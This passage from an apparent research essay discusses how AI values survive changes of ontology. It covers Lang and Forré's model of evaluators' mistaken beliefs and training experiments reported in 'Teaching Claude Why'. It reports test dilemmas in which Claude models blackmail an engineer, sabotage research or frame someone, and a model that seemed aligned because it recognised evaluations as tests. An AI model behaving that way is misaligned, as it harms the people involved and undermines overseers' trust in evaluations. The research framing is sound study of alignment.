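This seems promising for ontological crises, which Demski does not work through in detail. Suppose an agent values "there is a diamond here" at 10 and then learns that diamonds come in two kinds, of which the second makes up 1 per cent. It can leave the old value alone, and the rule then requires that

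0.99 · U(first kind) + 0.01 · U(second kind) = 10.

Both kinds of diamond could be worth 10. But the first could be worth 10.1 and the second 0.1, because 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 is also 10. If only one diamond in a billion were of the second kind, the agent could value it at minus one million and offset that by raising the value of the first kind by 0.001. The rule therefore preserves the value of ordinary diamonds but barely constrains the value of rare ones, which a strong optimiser might produce in bulk.

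A reviewer of the post agreed that the ontology problem is real but thought the framework offered "some hint of a solution at best". The reviewer asked what language the agent uses to construct its events, and how the values of those events should change as the agent learns. If the new ontology still contains comfortable rooms, the agent can keep its old value for them and ignore the underlying physics, but if its goal was to increase impetus and the new ontology has no such event, it still needs a translation.

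### Learning values from people who misjudge what they see

An agent that learns its goal from people's reactions has to allow for their mistakes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rated it highly when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI had known that they believed it was grasping the ball, it could have correctly concluded that they liked grasping.

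The theory that Lang and Forré build on this idea begins with features, the high-level properties in terms of which a person evaluates an AI's behaviour. It has three ingredients:

- λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present in a course of events ξ.
- ε(o) lists how strongly the person believes each feature to be present after seeing an observation o.
- R lists how much the person values each feature.

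The true value of a course of events is the sum of its features multiplied by their values, and the person's rating is the same sum with believed features in place of real ones:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)ᵢ · Rᵢ and rating(o) = Σ ε(o)ᵢ · Rᵢ.

The learner knows the features, the beliefs and the ratings, and wants to find G. It may be unable to, because two different versions of R can produce identical ratings. The uncertainty that remains is what Lang and Forré call the ambiguity, and they prove that it equals

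Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱).

Here ker ℰ is the set of changes to R that would not alter any rating, 𝒱 is the set of values for R that the learner considers possible, and Λ maps each such change to its effect on the true value of each course of events. There is no ambiguity if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the lists ε(o), where the weights can be negative. G(ξ) is then the same weighted sum of the ratings, whatever R is.

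In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates computer programs by four features. Lang and Forré supply the beliefs but no ratings, so suppose the evaluator values security flaws at −5, syntax errors at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

| Program | Flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
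| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The table gives what the evaluator believes. Program D actually has a security flaw that the evaluator missed.

The learner can infer from D that validity is worth 3. Then B shows that simplicity is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and A shows that a syntax error is worth 1 − 3 = −2. But the evaluator never noticed a flaw, so the ratings fit equally well whether a flaw is worth −5 or +5. A learner that settled on +5 would reward an AI for writing insecure programs.

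Adding program E, which is valid and has a flaw that the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity. Its rating is −5 + 3 = −2, so the learner can work out that a flaw is worth −5. The learner can also correct the evaluator's mistake, since it knows that D is worth −2, not 3.

The result depends on knowing what the evaluator believed. Suppose a learner had seen only A to D and assumed that the evaluator had noticed the flaw in D. It could still work out from A and C that validity is worth 3 and a syntax error −2. But it would then read D's rating of 3 as the value of a valid program with a flaw, and conclude that flaws don't matter.

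An AI's own features may be quite different from a person's. Lang and Forré define a linear ontology translation as a matrix Ψ that converts one set of features into the other, so that

Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ,

where λ̂(ξ) lists the AI's features. The matrix runs from the AI's ontology to the person's, just as φ runs from the new ontology to the old. Suppose the AI also has a model ε̂(o) of the person's beliefs in its own features, and Ψ converts this correctly as well. The AI can then look for values R̂ of its own features that reproduce the ratings. Such values exist, because ΨᵀR reproduces them exactly. If there is no ambiguity in the AI's features either, any R̂ that fits the ratings gives the correct G, and nobody ever has to write Ψ down.

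Lang and Forré's condition shows where a change of scientific theory would cause trouble, though they do not discuss such changes. Suppose the AI has separate features for mass and weight, in units that make the two equal on Earth, and people have rated only blocks on Earth, so every rated block has the form (x, x). A block on the Moon with a mass of 3 and a weight of 0.5 is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the ratings don't determine its value. If people valued heaviness at 1 per unit, the AI could assign r of that to mass and 1 − r to weight. The Moon block would then be worth 3r + 0.5(1 − r), which can be anything from 0.5 to 3 for r between 0 and 1.

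In disputed cases, the agent should ask people for guidance if it can't express the features of a new situation as a weighted sum of the features of situations they have already judged. This test works only for features the agent already has, so an agent that had yet to distinguish mass from weight would not have known to ask.

Prior knowledge can remove some ambiguity by shrinking 𝒱. In another example from Lang and Forré, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button, and the evaluator sees the grid only from one side. The ratings determine the true values only if the learner can assume that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the grid is. But the assumption has to be true. On the ring of identical places, a learner that assumed all places were equally good would have ruled out the goal of standing at place 3.

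The most speculative part of the proposal is how to obtain ε̂, the AI's model of what people believe. One suggestion is to ask the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, and another is to use an earlier version of the same AI, which might share people's blind spots. The second is appealing in an ontological crisis, because the agent may well have saved that version. But the method requires features to mean the same thing in both versions, and a change of ontology could easily prevent that. The translation also has to be linear. If an AI represented weight only through separate features for mass and the strength of gravity, a matrix could not recover weight, because that requires multiplying the two features.

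### Teaching reasons along with rules

Anthropic uses a much less formal method. It describes in ordinary English the values it wants its Claude models to have, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and uses the document in training. Anthropic generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules" and tries to explain the rules it does include. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct those rules itself, and to act well in cases the rules don't cover.

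Explaining why a value matters can help an AI choose between translations of it. An AI that has learned only to prevent deaths, defined as the heart stopping, may try to block a heart transplant. If it has also learned that death matters because the person never comes back, it has a reason to let the surgeon continue.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching an AI reasons improves its behaviour. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of further training. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

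| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows both show an AI declining to do wrong, but the answers in the third more often explain why. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent.

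Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs generalized better. Training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

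OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, documents about aligned AIs produced much the same scores as documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results need not conflict, but they show that the method is not reliable in general.

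Low rates of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly aligned in Anthropic's evaluations, until researchers found that it had recognised them as tests. The models that Kutasov and colleagues trained had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but they could still have noticed that it was artificial.

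These experiments changed the model's situation but left its ontology more or less as it was. A model that moves from giving advice to sending emails on a company's behalf still has the same concept of blackmail. The results therefore don't show whether Claude's values would survive if "person" or "harm" split into several concepts, as "mass" did. Reinforcement learning does alter a model's internal representations, so it is mildly encouraging that the benefits of the Anthropic documents lasted through it, but the experiments didn't measure whether the relevant concepts had changed.

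They do provide evidence about a closely related question, which is whether reasons can teach a model more than examples can. When two translations agree on every familiar case, only something like a reason can distinguish them, because examples of correct behaviour fit both. The drop from 15 to 3 per cent suggests that models can learn more from an explained decision than from the decision alone, although the explained answers may also have been better in other ways.

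More worryingly, they also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour evidently depended partly on believing that it was Claude. An upgrade could easily disturb an AI's concept of itself, particularly if the AI can make copies of itself or merge with other systems.

The experiment with blocks in weak gravity could directly test whether giving reasons helps if the experimenters told some of the agents that the blocks were there to hold lids down. That reason should still make sense in the new ontology, because lids and holding things down exist in both. "Because heavy blocks are better" would not help, since "heavy" is the word that needs translating.
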